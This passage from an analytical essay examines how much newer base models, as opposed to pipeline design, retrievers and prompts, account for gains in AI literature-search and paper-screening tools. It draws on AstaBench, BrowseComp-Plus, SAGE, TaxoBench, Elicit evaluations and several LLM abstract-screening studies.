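| Cited answers: Gemini 2.5 Flash to GPT-5 | +27.0 | −1.8 | −28.8 ± 9.0 | 12.6 of 33.1 (38%) |
| Cited answers: Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | +1.5 | −0.3 | −1.8 ± 4.6 | 0.6 of 7.6 (8%) |
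| Tables: Claude 3.5 Haiku to GPT-5 | +7.7 | +11.5 | +3.8 ± 6.8 | 9.6 of 20.9 (46%) |
| Tables: o3 to GPT-5 | −3.5 | +1.0 | +4.5 ± 7.0 | −1.3 of 9.7 (−13%) |

The model's share of the gain can change when only the old model is different and the new model, pipelines and tests stay the same. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the old model, the share on cited answers falls from 38% to 8%, and the previously large interaction is within the margin of error. With OpenAI's o3 as the old model, the share on tables becomes negative, though neither of the two model effects in that row is distinguishable from zero.

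No single percentage describes the model's share of a gain, because the share depends on which models are compared. Companies that sell these tools rarely upgrade from a model as weak as Gemini 2.5 Flash to one as strong as GPT-5. They usually move from one leading model to the next, which is closer to the rows for Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, where the swap made almost no difference in either pipeline. A few such upgrades can still add up to a large gain, so a comparison between models a year or two apart would show a much larger effect from the model than any single upgrade would.

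### Paper finding, with one score missing

PaperFindingBench has 267 test queries. Most ask for papers on a described subject, and the rest ask for a single known paper or for papers with certain authors, dates or citations. Asta Paper Finder, the specialised agent, scored 39.7 ± 3.1 using Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both older than GPT-5. ReAct scored 26.4 with GPT-5, 19.3 with o3 and 12.9 with GPT-4o. Paper Finder cost 6 cents a query, compared with 43 cents for ReAct with GPT-5.

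A specialised pipeline with old models beat a simple one with a new model by 13 points. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ReAct added 13.5 points. Moving from ReAct with GPT-4o to Paper Finder added 26.8, though this comparison is rough because Paper Finder also uses Gemini. D is missing because Ai2 gives no score for Paper Finder with GPT-5. If GPT-5 added nothing to Paper Finder, the model's Shapley share of the total gain would be 25%. If it added 13.5 points, as in ReAct, the share would be 33%.

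Paper Finder has the model reword the query several ways, searches for each version, and groups the passages it finds by paper. The model then judges each paper against a list of criteria. The program follows citations to and from the best papers, and has the model write new queries based on relevant papers that lie far from the original query. Ai2's engineers coded the order of these steps by hand. Bragg and colleagues say this took fewer model calls and was more reliable than giving the model more control, though they plan to make some parts more flexible.

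Ai2 took PaperFindingBench from its internal evaluation of Paper Finder. It chose queries on which Paper Finder had struggled, which puts Paper Finder at a disadvantage. But it also favoured queries for which Paper Finder found fewer good papers when any one of its components was switched off, which gives an advantage to agents that have all those components. Ai2 didn't know how many relevant papers exist for most queries, so it estimated the number by running lenient versions of Paper Finder and multiplying the result by 2 to 10. The scores are therefore better for ranking agents than for measuring how much of the literature each one finds.

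Rewording the instructions also changed the results. In October 2025, Bragg and colleagues revised the instructions for the search tasks to reflect the scoring more fairly, and the general agents' paper-finding scores rose while their costs roughly doubled. Paper Finder was unaffected because it replaces that part of the instructions with its own. It had scored more than twice as high as its closest rival at the August launch, but only about 50% higher after the revision. The models were the same in both versions, so part of Paper Finder's original advantage arose because ReAct's instructions hadn't adequately described the scoring.

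The gap is smaller when there is one paper to find. LitQA2-FullText-Search has 75 biology questions and checks whether the paper with the answer is among the first 30 results. Paper Finder found it for 90.7% of the questions and ReAct with GPT-5 for 82.7%, a difference within the margin of error. ReAct with o3 found it for 57.3%. A new model can apparently provide most of the benefit of a specialised pipeline on this task, but not when the user wants every relevant paper.

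### Did OpenAI train GPT-5 for simple agents?

Three specialised agents scored lower with GPT-5, but all three declines are within the margin of error. Scholar QA went from 86.2 with Claude Sonnet 4 to 85.9. Asta DataVoyager, which analyses datasets, went from 31.1 with o3 to 29.6, and Asta Code went from 16.3 with GPT-4.1 to 13.5, with an interval of more than nine points on each score. Ai2 guesses that the agents did worse because OpenAI tuned GPT-5 for ReAct-style loops, but it is safer to say that GPT-5 did not help them than that it harmed them.

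Other results also count against the guess. Ai2 describes Asta Code as a ReAct-style loop. Smolagents Coder is one too, and its coding scores did drop with GPT-5 by more than the margin of error. Asta Table Synthesis isn't one, yet it got its highest score with GPT-5. A narrower version of the guess might still be right. ReAct passes tool calls in the format that the model's maker designed for them, whereas Smolagents Coder has the model write them as Python. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 mainly on its own format, which could explain Smolagents Coder's decline. Scholar QA scores about the same with any good model, so it needs no such explanation.

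If Scholar QA already scores close to the highest achievable on this test, rewriting it as a ReAct-style loop would achieve nothing, and only a harder test could show whether newer models improve it. This matters for Ai2's further suggestion that specialised workflows may be losing their value.

### The 2026 rounds

In April 2026, Ai2 ran six newer models in ReAct: Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Opus 4.7 had the best overall score, 58.0%, compared with 53.0% for Asta v0, the agent that combines Ai2's specialised helpers. Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) reports large increases in coding and end-to-end research, but only moderate ones in literature understanding, where GPT-5.5 narrowly beat the best Claude model.

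The simple agent ran on newer models than Asta v0, whose score dates from 2025, when it used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3. The simple agent's lead therefore isn't clear evidence for the pattern Sutton would predict, in which a simple agent overtakes an elaborate one once the models are good enough. Most of the increase was also outside literature work. Ai2 ran all the new models in ReAct, and the round includes no new runs of Scholar QA, Paper Finder or Table Synthesis, so it fills in B for 2026 but leaves D empty.

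The newer models also ran at higher reasoning effort. Ai2 set GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 to "xhigh" and the Claude models to maximum, whereas ReAct had run at medium in 2025. The average cost per problem rose from $0.31 with GPT-5 to $1.61 with GPT-5.5 and $3.54 with Opus 4.7. The older models might have achieved some of the same gain with the same effort. *From Final Artifacts to Trajectories* (2026), a paper on training models to write from evidence, makes a more controlled comparison. It tests a model on AstaBench's literature tasks before and after that training, with the same tools, sampling settings, 15-round limit and judge.

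By April, the judge models that had graded ScholarQA-CS2 and the end-to-end tasks were no longer available, so Ai2 switched to newer versions from the same families and rescored the earlier results on its leaderboard. Ai2 found that the new ScholarQA-CS2 scores were comparable to the originals, but that the new end-to-end judge was notably stricter about fabricated results and placeholder code. A difference between an end-to-end or overall score in the 2025 paper and one on the 2026 leaderboard may therefore reflect the change of judge as well as the change of model. The two-by-two calculations above avoid this problem because all their scores come from the 2025 paper.

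*Scientific Agentic Intelligence via a Science-Aware Loop* (SAIL Model Team, IQuest Research, October 2026) introduced SAIL, a fairly small open model for literature research and scientific coding. The team reports that SAIL came first on ArxivDIGESTables among the models they compared. This ranking is hard to combine with Ai2's figures, because a different judge or different instructions could easily shift such scores by several points, as Ai2's own change of wording did.

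### What counts as the pipeline

SAIL makes it harder to separate the model from the pipeline, as the two-by-two test requires. Its developers used AI agents to study how it failed at literature searches, for example by exploring too narrowly or choosing badly among the papers it had found. The agents then built training tasks to correct each failure. Ai2's engineers dealt with similar problems by writing extra steps into Paper Finder. A company that replaced its old model with SAIL would record the improvement as a model effect, even though the gain came from the same kind of knowledge about searching that Ai2 put into its pipeline.

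The pipeline's gain also has several possible sources. Scholar QA differs from ReAct in how it retrieves passages, whether it reranks them, how many times it calls the model and how it formats the report, and AstaBench changes all of these at once. The pipeline's 34.9-point gain with Gemini 2.5 Flash therefore cannot be attributed to better retrieval in particular, and much of it may come simply from producing a complete report in the right format. On tables, the agent receives its papers at the start, so the pipeline's gain there does not come from finding papers.

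To separate retrieval from the rest of the pipeline, an experimenter would have to treat it as a third factor. They would then need eight scores instead of four, and would average over six possible orders of changing the factors instead of two. AstaBench doesn't vary the search engine in this way, but BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark with a fixed collection of documents, lets researchers change the retriever and the model separately.

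## Whether a newer model finds more of the relevant papers

A newer base model can write better queries and keep searching for longer, but it can't add papers to the index. Better queries and longer searches raise recall more when the tool leaves more of the searching to the model.

### Changing the model and the retriever separately

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) builds on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that are hard to research but have short, checkable answers. Agents normally answer them by searching the live web, which changes from month to month, so Chen's team replaced the web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and had it find pages supporting every clue. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking that the documents were enough to answer each question, and 830 questions remained.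 Most of the collection is decoys, pages that Google returned for parts of the questions. The average question has six documents with evidence and 76 decoys.

The questions are general rather than scholarly. A typical one gives several obscure clues and asks for a name or a number. An agent can stop once it has the answer, whereas a systematic reviewer needs every relevant trial. The test is therefore better evidence about how models and retrievers work together than about how much of the medical literature on a topic they would find.

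Nearly all the models had the same prompt and a search tool that returned five results at a time and showed roughly the first 400 words of each. The table gives the share of questions each model answered correctly with BM25 and with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a leading embedding model in August 2025.

| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Gain from the retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | +6.9 |
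| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | +20.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | +20.6 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | +14.2 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | +14.2 |

Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 added 41.3 points with BM25 and 34.7 with the embedding model, which was more than the gain from switching BM25 to the embedding model. By the Shapley formula, the language model accounted for 68% of the total gain. Replacing o3 with GPT-5 added only 6.6 points with either retriever, while the embedding model added 14.2 points with either language model, so the language model's share was 32%. The interaction, meaning the language model's gain with the embedding model minus its gain with BM25, was almost zero for the upgrade from o3 and −6.6 ± 6.1 points for the upgrade from GPT-4.1.

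With the same embedding model, o3 scored 28 points higher than GPT-4.1. Age does not explain the difference, because OpenAI released the two models within days of each other in April 2025. Unlike GPT-4.1, o3 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before acting. Search improved much more with this change in model type than with the next upgrade.

Chen and colleagues also measured the share of the evidence documents that each agent found during its searches. With the embedding model, GPT-4.1 found 37% and GPT-5 found 79%. Changing the language model can therefore more than double a search's recall while the index and the retriever stay the same.

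GPT-5's advantage is even clearer with BM25. When Chen's team searched BM25 with each question unchanged, the first 100 results contained only 4.7% of the evidence. GPT-5 saw about as many results, in 23 searches of five results each, and they contained 62% of the evidence. BM25 could therefore find much of the evidence when given the right queries.

Older models could mostly answer questions from documents they had failed to find themselves. When Chen's team gave them all the right documents, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions and the much weaker Qwen3-32B answered 83.3%. Newer models' gains on this test therefore come mostly from better searching.

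Some of the difference between models comes from how many searches they make. GPT-5 and o3 made more than 20 searches per question, GPT-4.1 about nine, and Qwen3-32B fewer than one. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B has adjustable reasoning effort, so it can be made to search more without changing the model. At low effort with the embedding model, it made about two searches per question and scored 13.4%. At high effort, it made 24 and scored 34.6%, ahead of the much larger gpt-oss-120B at low effort, which scored 24.9%. If a company changes the model and raises the effort at the same time, a gain from the extra effort can be mistaken for a gain from the new model.

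Models that hardly search gain little from a good pipeline. Chen's team let models open whole documents instead of reading only the beginnings. GPT-4.1 improved from 35.4% to 43.6%, but Qwen3-32B improved only from 10.4% to 11.7% because it rarely opened any documents.

Kumar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Paper Circle*, found a similar problem when they tested a dozen small open models in one paper-search pipeline with the same 50 queries. Scores improved less consistently with stronger models than they report. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models found the right paper for between 0% and 60% of the queries, and the newer Qwen3-Coder found it for 80%. BM25, which uses no language model, found it for 78%, one query fewer. Two of the largest models scored 12% and 2%, apparently because they almost never called the search tool. The queries favoured BM25 somewhat, since a script built them from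 phrases in the papers' titles, keywords and abstracts.

BrowseComp-Plus may favour o3 and related models because Chen's team dropped the questions for which o3 couldn't supply evidence. Its collection is also small. When the team added nearly 10 million web pages, the embedding model's lead over BM25 shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7 with Qwen3-32B. The retrievers kept the same ranking, and the team concludes that collection size doesn't affect it, but they ran only the two weakest agents on the larger collection. Elicit's index is more than ten times larger than that expanded collection.

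### When a better retriever makes the search worse

The embedding model beat BM25 with every agent in the original BrowseComp-Plus collection. Embedding models did much worse on scientific papers in *SAGE* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which has 1,200 questions about a collection of roughly 200,000 papers in computer science, natural science, healthcare and the humanities. Half of the questions describe a single paper through clues such as its year, its venue, a result in one of its figures and the references it shares with another paper. The other half are open-ended requests for background reading, with 10 to 18 relevant papers on average, depending on the field.

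Hu's team first let several agents search the web. GPT-5 identified 71.7% of the single papers, GPT-5-mini 62.3% and GPT-5-nano 45.9%, although all three made eight or nine searches per question. Gemini 2.5 Flash searched nearly twice as often as GPT-5 and found 38.0%. The number of searches does not fully explain these differences, and the stronger models probably wrote better queries.

The team then tested three retrievers on the fixed collection. They kept the same agent, Ai2's open model DR Tulu, and changed only its search tool. Two of the retrievers, gte-Qwen2 and ReasonIR, are embedding models built from large language models. The scores below are for five results per search.

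| Retriever | Single paper found | Recall on open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 75.8% | 25.5% |
| gte-Qwen2 | 46.9% | 26.0% |
| ReasonIR | 38.7% | 17.3% |

Hu and colleagues put BM25's advantage at about 30%, meaning percentage points. They attribute it mainly to a mismatch between the agent and the retriever. Developers train these embedding models on questions in ordinary language, but DR Tulu writes strings of keywords. For our psychiatrist, it might search for "lithium bipolar II depression RCT placebo". BM25 handles such a string well because it only matches words, whereas an embedding model has to work out a meaning from a list with no grammar, unlike most of its training data.

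A retriever that ranks first on a benchmark of well-formed questions can therefore make a tool worse, because the benchmark doesn't include the kind of queries that the tool's agent writes. In an agentic tool, poor results can also lead to worse queries, which make later results worse still. In one case, DR Tulu was looking for a paper on physics-informed heuristics. ReasonIR returned papers with "physics-informed" in their titles, DR Tulu read them and wrote more queries around that phrase, and the search moved further from its target. With BM25, similar queries didn't lead the search off topic.

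But keyword-like queries can't be the whole cause. Hu's team repeated the test with Search-R1, an open agent that writes its queries as natural sentences, and BM25 still scored highest, at 35.0% against 17.5% for gte-Qwen2 and 12.9% for ReasonIR. Chen and colleagues had also tested Search-R1 with BM25 and ReasonIR, but in their test ReasonIR scored higher, at 9.4% against 3.9% for BM25. Both tests used the same agent and the same two retrievers, so the reversal must come from the documents, the questions or the way each team set up its index.

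Hu and colleagues attribute this to the documents. The papers in SAGE are about twice as long as the pages in BrowseComp-Plus, and their evidence is scattered, whereas the answers in BrowseComp-Plus usually appear near the top. An embedding model that must compress a whole paper into one vector loses the details. I suspect the questions matter too. Many of the single-paper questions give the exact titles of related papers and the names of datasets, and keyword search is best at matching exact names. On the open-ended questions, which describe a research topic, BM25 and gte-Qwen2 performed about equally well.

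A model swap could create the same kind of mismatch if the new model writes queries that the tool's search system doesn't support. When GPT-5 searched the web for Hu's team, some of its queries began with "site:" and a web address, which tells Google to search only that website. A tool with its own index of papers might treat that as meaningless text. Neither team tested a swap of this kind. A tool that merges keyword and embedding results would have some protection, since a paper that one list misses can still appear in the other.

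Hu and colleagues found a way for a language model to improve search without writing queries. They had one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models read each paper and pick eight keywords, then added these to the top of the document along with the authors, year and venue. BM25's score on the single-paper questions rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, while the embedding models gained less than two points. A company could rerun this step whenever a better model came out, but it would have to pay for that model to read every paper in its index.

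### Finding a whole literature

Researchers writing a review usually want a large set of papers, and agents are much worse at this. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the topic of each of 72 highly cited surveys of research on large language models, then measured the share of the surveys' 3,815 cited papers that the agents found. The tests, run in November and December 2025, covered seven products. OpenAI's deep research tool in ChatGPT, running on o3, found the most, at 20.92%. Gemini found 15.23%, Grok 12.82% and Perplexity 6.61%.

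The team later ran three newer agents, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3, on the same surveys.

| Agent | Papers listed per survey | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 | 20.92% | 29.29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 23.75% | 13.73% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 171 | 25.14% | 8.00% |
| Kimi K3 | 66 | 20.89% | 18.71% |

The newer agents' recall rose only slightly, mainly because they listed more papers. Experts cited an average of 53 papers per survey, and o3 found about 11 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol listed 59 more papers per survey than o3, but only one or two of the additional papers were among those the experts cited.

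More than the model changed in this comparison, and some of the other changes probably held the newer agents back. The original agents received the survey's title and found the survey 119 times across 504 runs. To prevent this, Zhang's team gave the newer agents a neutral description of the topic and told them not to copy existing surveys. The team also ran the newer agents through APIs instead of the consumer products. o3's score of 20.92% seems to have been lucky, since it averaged 17.76% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Measured against that average, GPT-5.6 Sol gained six points instead of three.

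Qwen's apparent increase from 4.35% to 25.14% calls for even more caution, because the earlier Qwen product was instructed to list only papers available on one preprint server and listed a quarter as many papers as Qwen3.8-Max.

These agents are also better than their low scores suggest. Survey authors choose among many relevant papers, so a paper missing from their list may still be worth reading. An agent that lists 35 papers can find at most about two-thirds of a list of 53. The precision figures count any paper published after the survey as a mistake, which lowers agents' scores more as the surveys age. Even so, GPT-5 with web search reached only 26.3% on SAGE's open-ended questions, so TaxoBench is not the only benchmark where an agent found about a quarter of the target papers.

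### Two very different figures for Elicit

These benchmarks mostly test agents with general search tools. The most detailed independent evidence on a commercial literature tool comes from *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025). In February and March 2025, Lau and Golder asked Elicit the questions behind four completed reviews, on the harms of vaping, the cost-effectiveness of physical activity programmes in the UK, drugs for fertility treatment, and breast reconstruction. For each question, Elicit retrieved the 500 papers it ranked as most relevant and screened them against criteria the researchers had adjusted to match the review.

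Elicit's recall averaged 39.5%, ranging from 25.5% for physical activity to 69.2% for fertility, while the original searches averaged 94.5%. The preprint, *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Systematic Reviews*, gave averages of 37.9% and 93.5%, which Lau and Golder revised for publication. The comparison favours the original searches because it counts as relevant only the studies they found, plus 11 that only Elicit found, and leaves out any that both missed. The 11 extra studies are a point in Elicit's favour, and the four on fertility were not in MEDLINE or Embase, the main medical databases.

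Lau and Golder recorded where Elicit lost each study, which makes it possible to add up the losses across all four reviews.

| What happened to the original reviews' studies | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from Semantic Scholar, the index that Elicit searched | 15 | 8% |
| In Semantic Scholar but not among Elicit's 500 results | 76 | 39% |
| Among the 500 results but rejected in screening | 34 | 17% |
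| Found and kept | 70 | 36% |

Few of the losses came from the index. More than half came from the ranking, which put relevant papers below the cut-off of 500. A better embedding model or a longer list could have recovered some of those papers. A newer base model might also have recovered some if Elicit had let it write 20 different queries, as GPT-5 did in BrowseComp-Plus, but it would not have helped much in a search that ranked papers once against a single question. Lau and Golder give GPT-3 as Elicit's base model, which seems doubtful given how quickly the company adopts new ones, so the result can't be tied to a particular model.

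Elicit's reported advantage in precision comes from comparing its results after screening with the original searches' results before screening. Lau and Golder found that 41.8% of the studies Elicit kept were relevant, compared with 7.55% of the records from the original searches. Before screening, about 6% of Elicit's results were relevant by their counts (115 of 2,000 papers). Elicit's search was more precise than the original one for physical activity and breast reconstruction, but less precise for vaping and fertility.

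In May 2026, Elicit claimed, based on 888 Cochrane reviews, that a single semantic search retrieves 95% of the studies included in the final review. Because of four differences between the two figures, they can't be read as an improvement from 39.5% to 95%.

- **What counts as found.** Lau and Golder counted a study only if Elicit's search found it and its screening kept it. Elicit's 95% covers the search alone. By that definition, Elicit found 104 of the original reviews' 195 studies in 2025, or 53%. The definition accounts for about 14 points of the 55-point gap.

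- **The number of results.** Lau and Golder looked at 500 papers per question. Elicit's claim is for a single search, with no cut-off in the sentence that makes it, while Elicit now lets users gather up to 40,000 papers. A longer list can raise recall enormously without any better ranking. In BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-Embedding-8B put 14.5% of the evidence in its first five results and 76.7% in its first 1,000.

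- **The questions.** Only two of Lau and Golder's four reviews came from Cochrane. The vaping review collected other reviews, and the physical activity review collected economic analyses from one country, both of which are unusual things to search for. But Elicit's search also found only 20 of the 41 publications in the Cochrane review on breast reconstruction, so the type of review can't be the whole explanation. The wording differed as well. Lau and Golder wrote out each question at length, whereas the abstract *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, which seems to describe Elicit's evaluation because its screening and extraction figures closely match, says that the queries were the titles of the reviews.

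- **The date.** More than a year separates the tests, and Elicit's index grew from 126 million papers to 138 million. Elicit may well have improved its ranking in that time. If the 95% came from embeddings and a trained classifier, as Elicit's own descriptions of its search suggest, then changes to the rented base model contributed little to it.

Elicit also hadn't recommended the use that Lau and Golder tested. In an earlier evaluation, Elicit said it expected reviewers to start with papers from other sources and then add more with Elicit's search.

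The number of results Elicit returns has kept changing. *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages*, a 2026 scoping review, used Elicit for preliminary searches, partly because of Lau and Golder's results. The review's Elicit reports from February 2026 each ranked up to 1,000 records, and one from July ranked 5,000. The review didn't measure recall. A repeat of the 2025 test would have to report recall for the first 500 results as well as for the full list, because a longer list could raise recall even if the search hadn't improved.

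In July 2026, Elicit said that its search beat five other systems on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions for which experts have identified the relevant papers. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and because it compares systems at a single point in time, it doesn't show what any upgrade changed.

TaxoBench gives an independent result for Perplexity, but none of the independent tests above included Consensus or Undermind. None ran the same product on the same questions before and after its maker changed the base model. Lau and Golder's test would be good to repeat, because they published the wording of every question and the date they asked it.

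## Whether a newer model screens papers better

The effect of a model swap is easiest to see in screening. Every model gets the same list of papers, so a new model cannot gain by searching better. In the usual test, each model reads only titles and abstracts, so PDF parsing errors cannot affect the results. The model decides whether to include or exclude each paper, and its decisions can be compared with those in a published review. Most of the rest of the pipeline is the prompt, which contains the review's criteria and some instruction about doubtful papers. Changing that instruction can affect the results as much as changing the model.

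### Stricter or better

The screener in the lithium example kept 45 of the 50 relevant papers and 95 of the 950 irrelevant ones, so its recall and specificity were both 90%. Suppose a new model with the same prompt keeps 40 relevant papers and 45 irrelevant ones. Specificity rises to 95%, but recall falls to 80%. The new model may be no better at distinguishing relevant papers from irrelevant ones, and may just have a higher threshold for answering "include". In that case, a stricter prompt would have produced the same result with the old model.

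Medical statisticians have a measure that helps here, the *diagnostic odds ratio*:

odds ratio = [recall / (1 − recall)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)]

This ratio is 9 × 9, or 81, for the old model and 4 × 20, or about 80, for the new one. It stays roughly the same if a model only moves its threshold, but rises if the model separates the papers better. The measure is crude because one or two papers can change it greatly when recall is close to 100%, and it is infinite at exactly 100%.

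A better ratio doesn't guarantee a more useful tool, because reviewers care most about recall. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Literature Screening* (Sandner, Fontana and colleagues, 2025), Cochrane requires 99% recall of any tool that replaces human screeners, and none of the systems the paper reviewed reached that consistently.

### Six models on 23 Cochrane reviews

The largest early comparison shows the trade-off well, though it is now mainly of historical interest because all its models are at least two years old. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025) reran the searches from all 23 reviews in one 2023 issue of the Cochrane Database. They got 119,695 records with abstracts, of which the reviews had included 271. They chose prompts using a smaller set of 800 records, made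 up of the 271 relevant papers and 23 irrelevant ones per review.

They wrote one neutral prompt ("none") and four that favoured inclusion increasingly strongly ("mild", "moderate", "heavy" and "extreme"). Each model then screened the full collection with the prompt that had worked best for it. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Model and prompt | Recall | Specificity | Relevant papers lost | Irrelevant papers kept |
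|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, heavy | 100% | 41.9% | 0 | 69,400 |
| GPT-4o, extreme | 90.4% | 94.9% | 26 | 6,100 |
| Llama 3 70B, none | 84.1% | 77.6% | 43 | 26,800 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none | 82.3% | 98.2% | 48 | 2,100 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, heavy | 75.6% | 97.6% | 66 | 2,800 |

The oldest model had the highest recall because it kept more than half of the abstracts. Moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o would have spared the reviewers about 63,000 abstracts but lost 26 relevant studies. Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens to the abstracts afterwards. However, Sanghera's team chose GPT-3.5's prompt for its perfect recall but the other models' prompts for the best average of recall and specificity, so the table exaggerates the difference in recall. The team also developed its first prompt on GPT-3.5 and acknowledges that this may have favoured that model.

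Changing the prompt affected the results about as much as changing the model. On the 800 papers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a recall of 81.9% with the neutral prompt. With the "extreme" prompt, its recall must have been at least 99.6%, because combining it with GPT-3.5 and keeping only the papers both models accepted gave a recall of 99.6%. Sonnet's specificity must have fallen from 96.6% to 79% or less, because its average of recall and specificity was highest with the neutral prompt.

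Combining two models helped find more relevant papers without upgrading to a newer model. When Sanghera and colleagues kept every paper that either GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted, they recovered nine of the relevant papers that GPT-4o alone had missed, but also kept about 400 more irrelevant ones. Sandner and colleagues reviewed 11 earlier publications and concluded that the most effective systems used ensembles, calibration or advanced prompting and did not rely solely on the latest model. That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because six of the 11 publications got their best results with GPT-3.5 Turbo without comparing it with GPT-4.

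### What direct swaps have found

A few teams have run an old and a new model on the same papers. In *GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo in Title and Abstract Screening*, Oami, Okada and Nakada (2025) gave both models the same prompt and 16,669 citations from a Japanese sepsis guideline. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) summarises a 2024 comparison by Matsui's team on two medical reviews. *Comparing reasoning models for screening*, a page in the documentation of the screening package AIscreenR, covers newer models, using studies of FRIENDS, a programme for preventing anxiety in children. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o can also be compared on Sanghera's 800 papers, because both did best with the "extreme" prompt.

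| Papers | Old and new model | Recall | Specificity | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matsui, review 1 | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 90.0% to 80.6% | 70.9% to 99.6% | 22 to 1,030 |
| Matsui, review 2 | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 95.8% to 87.5% | 11.6% to 85.5% | 3 to 41 |
| Sepsis | GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo | 83% to 85% | 51% to 98% | 5 to 280 |
| Cochrane, 800 papers | GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o | 60.5% to 91.1% | 97.5% to 89.6% | 60 to 88 |
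| FRIENDS | GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.1 | 100% to 98.4% | 97.4% to 98.4% | infinite for the old model |

GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5 at telling relevant papers from irrelevant ones, even in Matsui's two reviews, where recall fell by eight or nine points. Almost all of the improvement was in specificity, so a reviewer who changed only the model would have had far less to read but, in Matsui's reviews, would have missed more relevant studies. The sepsis guideline included only 41 of its citations, so the two-point rise in recall there means nothing by itself.

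The change from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o went the other way. Recall jumped by 31 points, which looks like a breakthrough, but specificity fell by eight and the odds ratio rose only from 60 to 88, a difference that sampling error could easily produce. Most of the jump was probably a change of threshold. (Sanghera's table gives GPT-4 Turbo a balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, of 0.857. Its own recall and specificity average 0.790, and the other figures in the row agree with those two.)

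The FRIENDS test left little room for improvement. Out of roughly 2,500 papers, GPT-5.1 wrongly kept 41 and GPT-4o-mini wrongly kept 66, but GPT-5.1 rejected one relevant paper and GPT-4o-mini rejected none. The human coders had also disagreed about that paper, and the GPT-5 models may have been right to exclude it as a discussion with no results. GPT-5.1 cost $5.27 and GPT-4o-mini cost $0.40. The test used a prompt rewritten to suit GPT-5 models, which seem to handle several detailed instructions at once better than GPT-4 models do, but GPT-4o-mini still did very well with it. The test was a single run on a single topic.

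Weaker open models still had more room to improve. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, a 2026 review that screened papers with locally run models, found that recall rose from 67.5% with Llama 3.3 to 80% with Llama 4 Scout, at similar precision. Both models would have missed too many relevant studies to screen papers unsupervised.

### Has screening stopped improving?

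In October 2026, Huotala and colleagues compared eight newer models with seven older ones on SESR-Eval, a collection of 34,528 screening decisions from software engineering reviews. To save money, they ran only two of the new models on the whole collection, and all eight on a 5% sample. The average score rose from 0.347 to 0.365. Results varied more between reviews than between models, and the team calls the advantages of the newer, costlier models "very limited".

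The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the model's decisions match the reviewers' on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is no better than chance. The original lithium screener would score 0.50, and the stricter one, which lost five more trials, would score 0.59, because irrelevant papers are so common that keeping fewer of them outweighs the lost trials. An average score that barely changes can therefore hide changes in recall that matter a great deal to reviewers. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a set of recommendations for such tests, asks researchers to publish all four counts (relevant and irrelevant papers, kept and rejected) for every model, review and prompt. It also asks them to report the share of relevant papers lost and to use a version of MCC with an explicit weight.

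Part of the stall may come from the papers and criteria. Huotala's team notes that some of the criteria can't be judged from a title and abstract. If a review takes only trials with at least eight weeks of follow-up and the abstract doesn't mention follow-up, even a better model has to guess. The models also agreed with one another fairly well (0.830 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but only modestly with the human reviewers. The models may share mistakes that come from unclear criteria or doubtful human decisions, though any group of screeners will agree on the many obvious exclusions. When the team clarified the criteria, recall improved only slightly, so unclear wording can't be the whole problem.

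Software engineering reviews may also be harder to screen than medical ones, whose criteria tend to follow a standard pattern of population, intervention, comparison and study design. But medical results with recent models are mixed too. Huotala and colleagues report that Behrouzian's team tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.1 on 1,000 Cochrane abstracts in 2026. Recall ranged from 18% to 92% for the older model and from 32% to 72% for the newer one, so the newer model varied less, but its best recall was 20 points lower. Both models did better when they had to exclude a paper outright instead of labelling it "unsure".

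More favourable claims often depend on looser comparisons. *Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews* reports accuracy near 90% for GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro on papers about infected joint replacements, against about 70% in earlier studies, which covered other topics. Accuracy is also a poor measure for screening, since a program that rejected all 1,000 lithium abstracts would be 95% accurate. High recall alone is no better as a measure. In *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*, small models reached perfect recall, partly because the prompt was designed to produce it, but they let through many irrelevant papers.

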